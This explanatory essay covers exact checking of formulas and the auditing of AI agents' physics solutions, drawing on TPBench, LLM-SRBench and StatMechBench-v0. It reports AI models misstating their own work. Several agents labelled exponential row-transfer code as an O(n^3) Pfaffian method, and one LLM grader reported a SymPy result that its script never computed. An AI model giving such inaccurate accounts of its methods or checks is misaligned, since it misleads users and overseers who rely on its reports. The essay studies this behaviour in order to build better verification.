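The spin ring fits this scheme if we write $t$ for $e^K$ and multiply everything by $t^n$. For three spins, the truncated formula becomes $(t^2+1)^3$ and the true partition function becomes $2t^6+6t^2$. At $t=3$, modulo 101, these are 91 and 98, so the truncated formula is wrong. For $n$ spins the difference is $-(t^2-1)^n$, which is zero only at $t=1$ and $t=-1$. A test at a random remainder modulo $2^{31}-1$ would miss the error about once in a billion trials, however large the ring. Rounding hid the same error in decimal arithmetic for fourteen spins at $K=0.1$,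 but it can't do so in a finite field, where two remainders are either equal or not. The brute-force reference is still available, since each of the 16,384 configurations contributes a power of $t$.

Evaluating the formulas in decimals at hand-picked points has no comparable guarantee. The sanity check $K=0$, for example, corresponds to $t=1$, one of only two points at which the exact test fails. Choosing the decimals at random doesn't restore the bound, because the lemma covers only points where the polynomial is exactly zero, and a decimal comparison also accepts points where it is small. The polynomial $x^{20}$ has a single root, but it is below one in a million for every $x$ between 0 and 0.5. With a tolerance of one in a million, a test at a random decimal between 0 and 1 would accept it as zero about half the time.

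A test over a finite field can miss a difference between two formulas. The polynomial $101x$, for example, is zero everywhere modulo 101, so a careful checker repeats the test with a second prime. The method also requires a limit on the degree, and it applies directly only to polynomials and ratios of polynomials. The checker must first remove any logarithm or square root by substitution, as with $e^K$ here, and that is not always possible.

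Particle physicists rely on arithmetic modulo primes to calculate scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. A calculation can involve many thousands of integrals, and physicists solve a large system of linear equations to express them in terms of a few basic ones. The coefficients are ratios of polynomials in the particles' energies and masses. Solving the equations symbolically can produce intermediate expressions far longer than the final answer. In 2014, Andreas von Manteuffel and Robert Schabinger proposed solving them modulo primes instead, and in 2016 Tiziano Peraro extended the approach to functions of many variables.

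The program replaces the energies and masses with remainders, solves the equations, and repeats this at many points until it has enough values to work out the polynomials. It then turns each remainder back into an ordinary fraction. Modulo 101, for example, the remainder 34 can only represent 1/3 if the numerator and denominator are both at most 7. Finally, it evaluates the reconstructed formula at a new point, usually with a new prime, and compares the result with a direct solution of the equations. This comparison is very likely to detect a mistake in the reconstruction, but it cannot detect a mistake in the equations because both results depend on them.

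### Certificates that cover every case

An exact comparison for three spins, however it is done, shows nothing about four. A recurrence, a rule that gives each term of a sequence from earlier ones, can close that gap. The matrix $M$ for the spin ring satisfies

$$M^2 = 2e^K M - 2\sinh(2K)\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $M^n$ and adding up the diagonal entries gives

$$Z_{n+2} = 2e^K Z_{n+1} - 2\sinh(2K)\,Z_n$$

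Any two consecutive values of $Z$ therefore determine all the later ones. The formula $(2\cosh K)^n + (2\sinh K)^n$ satisfies the same recurrence, so showing that it gives $2e^{3K}+6e^{-K}$ for three spins and $2e^{4K}+12+2e^{-4K}$ for four is enough to prove it for every ring of three or more spins.

The starting values are essential because the truncated formula and the formula for an open chain also satisfy the recurrence, but both fail at three spins. The recurrence must also determine every new term. If it reads $(n-5)\,a_{n+1} = \dots$, the left side is zero at $n=5$, so the recurrence does not determine $a_6$, which must be checked separately.

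For sums of binomial coefficients, Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger found a way to make such proofs almost mechanical. Take the identity

$$\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nn = 2^n$$

Dividing by $2^n$ turns it into the claim that $F(n,k)=\binom nk/2^n$, summed over $k$, is always 1. The method looks for a second function, $G$, such that

$$F(n+1,k)-F(n,k) = G(n,k+1)-G(n,k)$$

The two functions are a Wilf–Zeilberger pair. Here we can take $G(n,k) = -\binom{n}{k-1}/2^{n+1}$. When we add up both sides over all $k$, each value of $G$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right side totals zero. The sum of $F$ is therefore the same for $n+1$ as for $n$. It is 1 for $n=0$, so it is 1 for every $n$.

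A checker does not need to know how anyone found $G$. It is enough to have the ratio $G/F$, here $-k/(2(n-k+1))$, which is known as the certificate. Dividing the equation for the pair by $F(n,k)$ gives

$$\frac{n+1}{2(n-k+1)}-1 = -\frac12+\frac{k}{2(n-k+1)}$$

One line of algebra confirms that both sides equal $(2k-n-1)/(2(n-k+1))$. The denominator is zero at $k=n+1$, so that case needs a separate check in the original equation, where both sides are $1/2^{n+1}$. Separating finding a certificate from checking it suits AI systems well, because the proof is equally valid however the model found the certificate, even by a lucky guess.

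Finitely many numerical checks can also prove a formula if the answer is already known to have a restricted form. If two polynomials in one variable have degree at most $d$, exact agreement at $d+1$ different points proves that they are equal. For example, once we have proved that the number of regions in a circle is a polynomial of degree at most four in the number of points, checking the formula against the first five counts is enough to prove it.

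Sometimes a single evaluation is enough. In the three-spin polynomials above, the coefficients are positive whole numbers that add up to 8, so no coefficient of their difference is larger than 8 in absolute value. At $t=9$ the highest power outweighs all the lower terms combined, even if every lower coefficient is 8 with the opposite sign. So the difference is zero at $t=9$ only if it is zero everywhere. Each of these tests requires a proven limit on the degree, the order of the recurrence or the size of the coefficients.

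### A symbolic checker for physics solutions

Research problems rarely come with a second expression to compare with the final answer, but a computer algebra system can still recalculate individual steps of a derivation. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an automatic checker based on this idea. They tested it on the three hardest of the five levels in TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research.

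A language model wrote 50 solutions to each problem. A program turned each final formula into a Python function and ran it on five test inputs, and solutions with identical outputs counted as one. The same model then graded the remaining solutions. It split each derivation into numbered steps, wrote and ran a SymPy script for each calculation, compared the output with the result given in the solution, and scored the whole solution 0 or 1. The model repeated the grading, and the scores were averaged. If several solutions tied for the highest average score, the model compared them in pairs.

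With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as both author and grader, the results were:

| How the answer was chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judges whole solutions, no SymPy | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy checker | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice among the 50 | 85.7% | 63.6% |

The apparently large improvement at Level 5 comes from two problems, as the checker solved six and the majority vote four. At Level 4, the checker solved ten and the majority vote eleven. Gao and colleagues also tested two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Across all seven comparisons on TPBench, the checker got 48 of 86 answers right and the majority vote 42, though many problems are counted more than once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both methods scored 80% on 20 questions from the AIME,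 a mathematics competition. The checker probably helps on hard physics, but the evidence for a big effect is weak.

It is also unclear how much SymPy helped. At Level 5, asking the model for a verdict on the whole solution did no better than a single attempt. The checker instead went through the derivation step by step and ran scripts, and Gao and colleagues credit both.

On average, the grader split a solution into 8.2 steps and used a script for 83% of them. SymPy could handle the algebra of polynomials and their ratios, standard derivatives and integrals, and residues (quantities used to evaluate integrals of complex functions). It could only partly handle approximations and limits, and it could not check general tensor calculations in general relativity or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory. The grader sometimes marked down correct solutions because it could not verify their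 steps. The models are from 2025, and newer ones might do much better, but these gaps would remain because they come from SymPy.

One worked example shows the checker at its best. The problem concerned the clustering of galaxies and required the integral of $x$ times a bell curve of width $\sigma$, from a cutoff $\nu$ upwards. The solution claimed

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\nu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

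SymPy returned the same expression with $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$. A numerical test at $\sigma=1$, the most natural value to try, would have missed the error. The grader found a similar mistake in a second integral and rejected the solution.

In the last step of the same example, the solution's formula contains $1+\mathrm{erfc}(y)$, where $\mathrm{erfc}$ is a standard function for the tail of a bell curve. The algebra instead leads to $1+\mathrm{erf}(y)$, where $\mathrm{erf}(y) = 1-\mathrm{erfc}(y)$. The grader's script tested the version with $\mathrm{erf}$ and marked the step correct. SymPy's check of that version was right, but unless this is a misprint, the solution contained a different formula.

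Another example, about particles created in the early universe, has a more serious problem. The solution gave the imaginary part of an integral as $-\sqrt{k^2-m^2a^2}/H$, and the grader reported that SymPy had found $-\sqrt{k^2-m^2a^2}/(Ha)$. But the script never calculated the integral. It began from an expression that the model had written down, whose imaginary part, with $X = k/(ma)$, is

$$-\frac{ma}{H}\sqrt{X^2-1} = -\frac{\sqrt{k^2-m^2a^2}}{H}$$

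This is the solution's own result. The script as printed could not have produced the output that the grader reported, so the example does not show that SymPy found an error. In another step, the "script" contained only reasoning written as comments. Gao and colleagues point out the missing integration and code, and call this verification less convincing than the first. They also say that the grader reported only this one error, although the solution was far from the expert answer.

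The number of steps with scripts may therefore be higher than the number SymPy has verified. Someone has to confirm that each script ran and tested the formula in the solution. Gao and colleagues don't report an error rate against human grading, which would show how often the checking went wrong.

They planned to build better tools for tensor calculations next. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) took a stricter approach to a different task, in which AI agents design experiments to discover physical laws. Language models propose the laws and the experiments, but ordinary programs do all the validation. This removes the risk that a model misreports its own check, but it limits validation to checks that someone has programmed in advance.

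### Good fit, wrong formula

Research on discovering laws from data also provides the most direct measurements of how often a formula fits the numbers but is still wrong. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems, in which a model must find the equation behind a table of data, given a description of the variables. In 111 problems, the answer is a known physics equation rearranged into an unfamiliar form, which makes it harder for a model to recite from memory. The equations in the other 128 combine familiar terms from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science with plausible invented ones.

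They scored fit and form separately. An equation passes on fit if its error is at most 10% at every test point. For form, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the equation is equivalent to the true one, leaving aside the values of the constants. The table shows two discovery methods that both used GPT-4o-mini to propose equations:

| Problems | LaSR: fit | LaSR: form | LLM-SR: fit | LLM-SR: form |
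|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 50.5% | 6.3% | 39.6% | 31.5% |
| Chemistry | 38.9% | 2.8% | 52.8% | 11.1% |
| Biology | 20.8% | 8.3% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Physics | 31.8% | 9.9% | 36.4% | 9.9% |
| Materials science | 72.0% | 28.1% | 88.3% | 20.2% |

In most rows, far more equations fit the data than have the right form. On the rearranged equations, LaSR fits the data better than LLM-SR but finds the right form only a fifth as often. Choosing between them by fit would therefore favor LaSR, which usually gets the equation wrong. In materials science, LLM-SR fits better, but LaSR finds the right form more often.

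A wrong equation can fit the data, as one of the invented chemistry terms shows. It makes a reaction rate proportional to $A^2/(1+\beta A^4)$, where $A$ is a concentration. If this were the whole law, the simpler formula $A^2$ would have a relative error of exactly $\beta A^4$, so it would pass the 10% test as long as all the data had $\beta A^4$ below 0.1. At three times the concentration where $\beta A^4 = 0.1$, $\beta A^4$ is 8.1 and the simple formula is about nine times too large. Shojaee and colleagues tested the equations on data outside the original range, and every method did worse there. Methods that found the right form more often also predicted this new data better, so the test is worth running when nobody knows the true equation.

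The scores for form also have weaknesses. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems, and the roughly seven disagreements are a substantial error when some of the scores are below 10%. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), the judge decides whether any values of the constants could make the two equations equivalent. Taken literally, this rule would accept $ax+bx^2$ when the true equation is $cx$, even if the fitted $b$ is large, because $b$ could be zero. An equation can also have the right form but poor constants. When GPT-4o-mini proposed equations for the rearranged problems without seeing any data, 7.2% had the right form and 6.3% fitted.

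*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested several methods on the 128 problems with invented terms and reports that they still found the right form in less than 10% of cases.

When a formula fits the data but has the wrong form, the cause may lie partly in the data, because different laws can make identical predictions. For example, the voltage of a discharging capacitor, $V_0e^{-t/RC}$, depends on the resistance $R$ and the capacitance $C$ only through their product, so no measurement of the voltage can determine them separately. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program checks for such cases symbolically. It takes the derivative of the prediction along a combined change in the parameters, such as raising $R$ and lowering $C$ by the same percentage, while keeping the time and other experimental settings as symbols. If the derivative simplifies to exactly zero, no experiment of that kind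 can detect the change near the parameter values tested. When there is no formula to differentiate, the program tests many sampled experiments instead, and Shetty and Braga-Neto treat the result as evidence about those experiments only.

They applied the method to DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that grades AI models both on predicting how objects move and on explaining the underlying law. In two of its simulated worlds, the top grade for explanation depended on a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, but these failures are weak evidence about the models because the data could not show the required answer. In worlds without this flaw, 5 of the 9 accurate attempts failed on explanation, although the experiments could have revealed the law.

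## Checking the mechanism an AI claims to have used

Some agents in DiscoverPhysics predicted the motion of objects accurately but misstated the law behind it. Similarly, an agent may write a program that computes exact values correctly but give a false mathematical explanation of how it works or how far it will scale. Zhao and Zhao built a small benchmark, StatMechBench-v0, that scores the program and the explanation separately.

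### Six problems about spins

Each problem describes a system of $n$ spins and asks for its partition function. The agent must return Python code that computes it, a statement of how the number of steps grows with $n$, and a tractable class, which is one of nine labels for the mechanism that makes the calculation feasible. If the number of steps is $O(n^3)$, it grows no faster than a constant times $n^3$.

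| Problem | Values of $n$ | Accepted label | Reference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain, equal couplings | 6, 10, 14 | transfer matrix | $O(n)$ |
| Open chain, random field on each spin | 6, 10, 12 | transfer matrix | $O(n)$ |
| $L \times L$ grid that wraps round in both directions (a torus) | 9, 16 | transfer matrix | $O(L\,2^{2L})$ |
| Flat $L \times L$ grid, couplings of mixed sign | 9, 16 | Pfaffian | $O(n^3)$ |
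| Every pair of spins interacts, signs follow a given pattern | 6, 10, 12 | gauge transformation | $O(n)$ |
| Random network, three neighbours per spin, random signs | 8, 10 | no efficient method known | $O(2^n)$ |

The Pfaffian method turns the sum over states into a determinant. A gauge transformation redefines some spins to remove minus signs from the couplings. The random network is a negative control, where the right response is to admit that no shortcut is known and add up all the states.

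A checking program runs the agent's code on five random sets of parameters at each size and compares the output with brute force. Every value must match to within the usual one part in a million, and the code must finish within 30 seconds. If the code fails, the agent receives the number of failed samples and the size of the errors, but never the correct values. It can then revise its answer, for up to five rounds.

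Zhao and Zhao tested seven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of eight configurations. Each problem had a canonical wording, which used the textbook names, and a paraphrase, which removed words such as "Ising", "spin glass" and "torus" and renamed the variables but kept the formula.

### Correct values with the wrong account

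Every configuration eventually passed the numerical check on all six problems, so the final numerical score couldn't separate them. The other scores could. The table gives the number of problems, out of six, for five of the configurations:

| Configuration | Wording | Values correct at first attempt | Accepted label at first attempt | Stated cost passed the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | canonical | 5 | 6 | 6 |
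| | paraphrase | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | canonical | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| | paraphrase | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash Thinking | canonical | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | paraphrase | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal effort | canonical | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| | paraphrase | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | canonical | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| | paraphrase | 5 | 5 | 6 |

At minimal effort, GPT-5.4-mini got every value right at the first attempt on both wordings, but misstated three of twelve costs. At high effort, it did not get every value right at the first attempt, but all of its stated costs passed. This is good evidence that a model can produce correct values while giving an incorrect account of how it got them. The table is poor evidence about which model is best, because with only six problems, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

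The mismatch between correct values and the claimed method was clearest on the flat grid. The canonical wording tended to prompt a Pfaffian construction, which some models could not implement correctly. The paraphrase led to a simpler program that works through the grid row by row with a transfer matrix. That program gives the right values, but its running time is exponential in $L$, and some agents still called it a Pfaffian method with $O(n^3)$ running time. Zhao and Zhao take this as a sign that the models may be recalling memorized labels.

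The label score doesn't detect this error because it measures only whether the label matches the accepted one, not whether it describes the code. If the accepted label is "Pfaffian", an agent that gives that label to a row-transfer program gets full marks, while one that correctly calls the same program a transfer matrix loses the mark. Some labels marked wrong in the table may therefore describe the code accurately, and some marked right may not. Only the audit of stated computational requirements could detect the mismatch.

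In the negative control, the models consistently identified the random network as a case with no known efficient method, as intended. However, the general instructions told agents to choose that label if they believed no fast algorithm existed, and the canonical wording of the problem repeated the option and added that the tests would be small. The result therefore shows that the models will choose the label when the prompt explicitly offers it. It is weaker evidence about whether they would admit failure on a research problem where nobody had suggested that option.

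### What the feedback can correct

Numerical feedback worked well on sign errors, and a small example of the Pfaffian method shows why. The method relies on counting the ways to pair off the points of a network so that a line joins each point to its partner. The four corners of a square have two such pairings, one using the horizontal sides and the other using the vertical sides.

To count the pairings with a determinant, we give every line a direction and build a matrix $A$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is $+1$ if a line runs from $i$ to $j$, $-1$ if it runs from $j$ to $i$, and 0 if there is no line. For four points, the square root of the determinant is the size of the expression

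$$A_{12}A_{34} - A_{13}A_{24} + A_{14}A_{23}$$

which is the Pfaffian of the matrix. Number the corners in order round the square. The diagonals have no lines, so the middle term is zero. With the directions 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→4, the result is $1 + 1 = 2$, which is correct. If we reverse the last line, it becomes $1 - 1 = 0$.

One wrong direction therefore makes the two pairings cancel when they should add. An error of that size is obvious in the feedback, although the feedback does not identify its source. The agent can look for the mistake or switch to a simpler method. Most configurations needed at most one revision.

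A wrong label produces no such message because the checking program never reads the label or the stated cost, so two submissions with the same code and different labels get identical feedback. The rounds also end once the values pass. In five of the rows in the table, all six programs passed at the first attempt. Of these 30 programs, five had a label other than the accepted one and five had a stated cost that failed the audit, and there was no later round in which to correct them.

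Feedback may lead an agent to give a false account of its method. After a failed Pfaffian attempt, the agents often fell back on a row-transfer program. If an agent makes this switch without changing the label, the code now works and its numerical score rises, but the label no longer describes the method, as it did when the code was faulty.

### Why speed on small grids is no guide

It might seem easy to expose an exponential program by timing it. On grids of 9 or 16 spins, that doesn't work. A simple row-transfer program stores one number for each of the $2^L$ arrangements of a row. Moving to the next row combines every old arrangement with every new one, which takes $2^{2L}$ steps, and there are $L$ rows. A Pfaffian program has to compute a determinant, which takes about $n^3 = L^6$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

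| $L$ | Spins | Row transfer, $L\cdot 2^{2L}$ | Pfaffian, $L^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 192 | 729 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 36 | 24,576 | 46,656 |
| 7 | 49 | 114,688 | 117,649 |
| 8 | 64 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 400 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |

The exponential method requires less computation than the alternative at both sizes in the benchmark. It starts to require more only near $L = 8$, where a brute-force sum would have $2^{64}$ terms, too many to compute a reference value.

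The crossing point also depends on how well each program is written. A row-transfer program that adds one spin at a time takes about $L^2\cdot 2^L$ steps, which stays below $L^6$ until $L = 16$. *Inference and Sampling of K33-free Ising Models* (2018) gives a Pfaffian method for planar networks that takes about $n^{3/2} = L^3$ steps, fewer than either row-transfer program at every size. A single timing at 16 spins therefore mostly reflects the implementation.

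The 30-second limit doesn't rule out brute force either. Adding up all the states of 16 spins is almost instant, so a program that did this would finish in time even if the agent had claimed an $O(n)$ running time.

### When the Pfaffian method applies

An AI agent that claims to have used a mechanism implies that the problem has the structure the mechanism needs and that its program uses that structure. A reviewer can check whether the problem has the structure without running any code.

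The Pfaffian method applies to spins because a sum over spins can become a count of pairings. The product $ss'$ of two neighbouring spins is always $+1$ or $-1$, so

$$e^{Kss'} = \cosh K\,(1 + ss'\tanh K)$$

Multiplying out these factors produces one term for every selection of neighbouring pairs. When we sum over the spins, a term cancels if any spin appears in it an odd number of times. On the ring, only two selections remain, the one with no pairs and the one with all $n$, and these give the two terms of the transfer-matrix formula. On a grid, the remaining selections are sets of closed loops. If we replace each spin with a small cluster of points, each set of loops corresponds to ways of pairing the points along the lines of the enlarged network. Each line has a weight, and a determinant can add up the weighted pairings.

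All the terms must have the same sign. *Inference and Sampling of K33-free Ising Models* states the condition for this. If a loop has an even number of points and removing them leaves a network that can still be paired off, an odd number of the loop's lines must point the way we walk round it. In the square above, the correct directions have three lines pointing our way and the faulty ones have four. When a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, suitable directions always exist and a program can find them in time proportional to the number of points.

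For other networks, there may be no suitable directions. Suppose each of three points has a line to each of three others. The points can be paired in six ways, so the method would need a 3-by-3 table of $+1$s and $-1$s whose determinant is 6 or $-6$. The determinant has six terms, three of which have a minus sign in front. Each entry of the table appears in exactly two terms, so its sign cancels when we multiply all six together, and the product is $-1$ whatever directions we choose. Six terms with the same sign would multiply to $+1$, so the terms can't all have the same sign.

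A quick count often shows that a network is not planar. A planar network of $n \ge 3$ points, with at most one line between any two, has at most $3n-6$ lines. Six spins that all interact with each other give 15 lines, above the limit of 12, so the standard Pfaffian method cannot apply. If the network has no triangles, the limit drops to $2n-4$. The 4-by-4 torus has no triangles, and its 32 lines exceed the limit of 28, so it isn't planar either. When the count is inconclusive, standard algorithms can test planarity in time proportional to $n$.

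The checker must also look for a magnetic field, which favours one direction of each spin. A field has the same effect as coupling every spin to one extra spin that always equals $+1$, and the graph must still be planar when the lines to that spin are included. A 3-by-3 grid, for example, becomes non-planar. In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest energy of planar systems in a field is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it and most computer scientists expect that none exists. An open chain remains planar with the extra spin, so the Pfaffian method would work on both chain problems in the benchmark, although the benchmark accepts only "transfer matrix" for them.

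The standard method doesn't work for a non-planar network, but a more elaborate method may. *An Odd Pfaffian Number* (2026) studies how many Pfaffians must be combined to get the right total. For networks on a torus, four are enough. Bruria Kaufman had already found an exact formula for a torus with equal couplings in 1949, so the torus problem has a polynomial solution as well as the accepted exponential one. But the number of Pfaffians can grow quickly, and *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pfaffian Number of Graphs* (2026) concerns networks that need exponentially many. An agent that proposes to combine several Pfaffians should state how the number grows with $n$.

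If the agent supplies the directions of the lines, a program can test them. *Pfaffian Recognition is in coRP* (2026) describes a test that evaluates polynomials at random points, with an error bound from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The test always accepts valid directions, and each trial rejects invalid ones with probability at least one half. The probability that twenty independent trials all accept invalid directions is less than one in a million.

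### Summing out one spin at a time

Another group of methods removes the spins one by one. In the ring, the spin $s_2$ interacts only with $s_1$ and $s_3$, so we can add up its two values immediately:

$$\sum_{s_2} e^{Ks_2(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

The result depends only on $s_1$ and $s_3$, so these two spins become neighbours and the ring has one spin fewer. In general, removing a spin with $k$ neighbours produces a table with $2^k$ entries and makes all those neighbours adjacent to one another. The amount of computation depends on the largest number of neighbours that any spin has when we remove it. This number is the width of the removal order, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any order.

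The calculation takes about $n\cdot 2^k$ steps for $n$ spins and treewidth $k$. An open chain has treewidth 1, so the label for bounded treewidth is as accurate for it as "transfer matrix". A ring has treewidth 2. A flat $L \times L$ grid has treewidth $L$, so the number of steps grows exponentially with $L$. Going through the grid one spin at a time is the more efficient row-transfer method from the comparison of step counts. In a large random network with three neighbours per spin, the treewidth usually grows in proportion to $n$.

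A treewidth value for one system size isn't enough to support a claim of polynomial scaling. The checker needs to know how the treewidth changes as the system grows. The 4-by-4 grid has a treewidth of only 4, but the treewidth of an $L$-by-$L$ grid increases with $L$.

Finding the exact treewidth of an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but the agent can supply the order in which it removes the spins. A program can then follow that order and count each spin's neighbours at the step when it is removed. The largest count is a proven upper bound on the treewidth. The simplest way to refute a claimed treewidth is to show that every spin in the original network has more neighbours than the claim allows, because the first spin removed would already exceed it. If all 12 spins interact with one another, the treewidth is 11, and removing them one at a time takes almost as much computation as brute force.

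That network is also far from planar, yet it is one of the easiest problems in the benchmark. Failing these tests refutes the mechanism the agent named, but the problem may still be easy for another reason. This one is easy because of the signs of its couplings.

### Signs around a loop

In this problem, known as the Mattis model, each spin has a fixed number $\xi_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the coupling between spins $i$ and $j$ is $\xi_i\xi_j$. We can define new spins $t_i = \xi_is_i$. Each term $\xi_i\xi_js_is_j$ then becomes $t_it_j$, and all the minus signs disappear. The total is unchanged because the new spins run through the same $2^n$ combinations as the old ones. Since every pair now interacts in the same way, the energy depends only on the number $m$ of new spins that equal $+1$:

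$$Z = \sum_{m=0}^{n}\binom nm e^{\frac K2\left[(2m-n)^2-n\right]}$$

This sum has $n+1$ terms, compared with $2^n$ for brute force. For three spins it gives $2e^{3K}+6e^{-K}$, the same as the three-spin ring, because every two spins in a ring of three are neighbours.

An agent might claim that a similar redefinition of spins, called a gauge transformation, can make all the couplings in some other set positive. Redefining one spin reverses the sign of every coupling attached to it. A closed loop through that spin uses exactly two of those couplings, so the product of the signs around the loop does not change. The claim can therefore be true only if the product is $+1$ around every loop, and a single loop with product $-1$ disproves it. Physicists call such a loop frustrated, a term Gérard Toulouse introduced in 1977.

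Conversely, if every loop has product $+1$, we can make every coupling positive. We set $\xi = 1$ for one spin and move outwards along the lines, giving each new spin the value that makes the coupling positive. Each remaining line closes a loop, and since that loop's product is $+1$, the line's coupling becomes positive too. In a connected network, the number of independent loops to check is the number of lines minus the number of spins plus one. A flat 4-by-4 grid has 24 lines and 16 spins, so checking its nine small squares is enough. If the signs are random and equally likely, all nine products are $+1$ with probability 1/512.

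Two squares of four spins show what is at stake. Suppose that the couplings all have strength $J$ and that their signs, going round the first square, are $+, -, -, +$. The product is $+1$. The spin between the two negative couplings is $s_3$, and replacing it with $-s_3$ makes all four positive. The partition function is that of the ordinary four-spin ring:

$$Z = 2e^{4K}+12+2e^{-4K}$$

In the other square, the signs are $+, +, +, -$ and the product is $-1$. Redefining the spin between the last positive coupling and the negative one only moves the minus sign to the neighbouring side. No arrangement of the spins satisfies all four couplings, meaning that each pair with a positive coupling agrees and each pair with a negative one disagrees. In every state, either one coupling or three are unsatisfied. Eight of the 16 states have one unsatisfied coupling and eight have three, so

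$$Z = 8e^{2K}+8e^{-2K}$$

At $K=1$ the values are 121.2 for the first square and 60.2 for the frustrated one. The first square has two lowest-energy states, and the frustrated one has eight. An agent that claimed to have removed the last minus sign would fail a numerical test here.

In a longer ring, the same false claim can pass a numerical check. A frustrated ring of $n$ spins has the partition function $(2\cosh K)^n-(2\sinh K)^n$, while the ordinary ring has a plus sign between the two terms. For fourteen spins at $K=0.1$, the two functions differ by about two parts in $10^{14}$, far below a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Multiplying the signs of the fourteen couplings reveals the error at any temperature. The truncated formula from the beginning, $(2\cosh K)^n$, lies exactly halfway between the two functions, so at this temperature it would pass for either ring.

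### Reading and timing the code

A flat grid is planar whatever program the agent writes for it, so a planarity check would have passed the false Pfaffian labels that Zhao and Zhao found. Catching them requires examining the code.

A program's loops and array sizes usually show which method it uses. A brute-force program loops over all combinations of $n$ spins, so it contains `2**n` or `repeat=n`. A row-transfer program contains `2**L` or `repeat=L`. A Pfaffian program builds a matrix whose side is a fixed multiple of $n$, assigns directions to the lines and computes a determinant. For the Mattis model, the code should use the pattern $\xi$ only to redefine the spins, and then loop over $n+1$ values.

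An array's size alone can be misleading, so it is important to read how the code computes it. At $L=4$, the largest grid the benchmark tests, $2^L$ and the number of spins $n$ both equal 16, so a row-transfer matrix and a matrix with one row per spin are both 16 by 16.

Exponential work can also be easy to miss inside a recursive function or a library call, so it helps to time the program on larger systems. Going from $L=4$ to $L=5$ multiplies the row-transfer work in the table by 5 and the Pfaffian work by 3.8, a difference that would be hard to detect in timings on a real computer. From $L=10$ to $L=11$ the factors are 4.4 and 1.8, and from $L=20$ to $L=21$ they are 4.2 and 1.3. As $L$ increases, this factor approaches 1 for polynomial growth but not for exponential growth.

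Timing needs no reference value, so the 16-spin limit of the brute-force check does not apply. The simple row-transfer program also runs into a memory limit. At $L=15$, its full matrix has $2^{30}$ entries and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, while a matrix with one row per spin has about 50,000 entries.

If a program uses one method for small systems and another for large ones, the brute-force comparison tests only the small-system method. Checking the large-system method requires another reference, such as a separately written row-transfer program at $L=10$, where brute force is infeasible. Timing alone also cannot identify the mechanism, since several methods run in polynomial time.

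Zhao and Zhao propose a similar combination of checks: analyzing the computing resources the code needs, verifying the steps algebraically, and examining properties of the network such as planarity, treewidth, symmetry and connectivity. For systems of more than 16 spins, they suggest getting reference values from random sampling and tensor networks, which break a large sum into smaller ones. They have not tested this combination, so nobody knows how many false accounts it would catch or how many true ones it would reject.

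The existing audit shows how a check can reject a true account. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the cost of the torus problem as $O(n\,2^{\sqrt n})$, which is exponential in $L$ because $\sqrt n = L$. But the audit matches text and looked for the letter $L$, so it marked the answer as dishonest. Without that false alarm, V4-Pro would have had a clean record on both wordings, as Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini at high effort did.

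The benchmark has agents justify their label in two to six sentences, which a program cannot verify. A future version could instead ask for the directions of the lines, the removal order or the pattern $\xi$, depending on the mechanism, and test the agent's answer. It should also include less familiar problems. All six current problems come from textbooks, so the models may have seen their solutions many times. Mistakes about mechanism could be more common in research, where there is no standard label to remember.

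### If the number is all someone needs

Someone who only needs a number, such as the partition function of a 4-by-4 grid, can reasonably object that the mechanism doesn't matter. Brute force has confirmed values like this one, so they lose nothing if the agent calls a row-transfer program a Pfaffian method. By the estimates above, row transfer may even be the better choice at that size. Requiring a correct label as well would mean rejecting a useful program because of its description.

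The objection is right for systems of a size that someone has checked, but the stated running time starts to matter for larger ones. At a billion steps per second, the more efficient row-transfer program would take under half a second at $L=20$, but about 20 days and nine terabytes of memory at $L=40$. A method that really took $n^3$ steps would finish the $L=40$ case in about four seconds. Someone who relied on the label to plan a study of large grids would discover the difference only after starting.

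Physicists also use a mechanism to draw conclusions they never compute directly. If a gauge transformation removes all the minus signs, the system has the same thermal properties as an ordinary magnet, and researchers can apply everything already known about magnets. For a frustrated system, that inference gives the wrong number of lowest-energy states, as in the four-spin square. Zhao and Zhao hope that agents will eventually help with open problems such as the error rates that quantum computers can tolerate. In such work, researchers are often looking for the mapping from a new problem to a familiar one.

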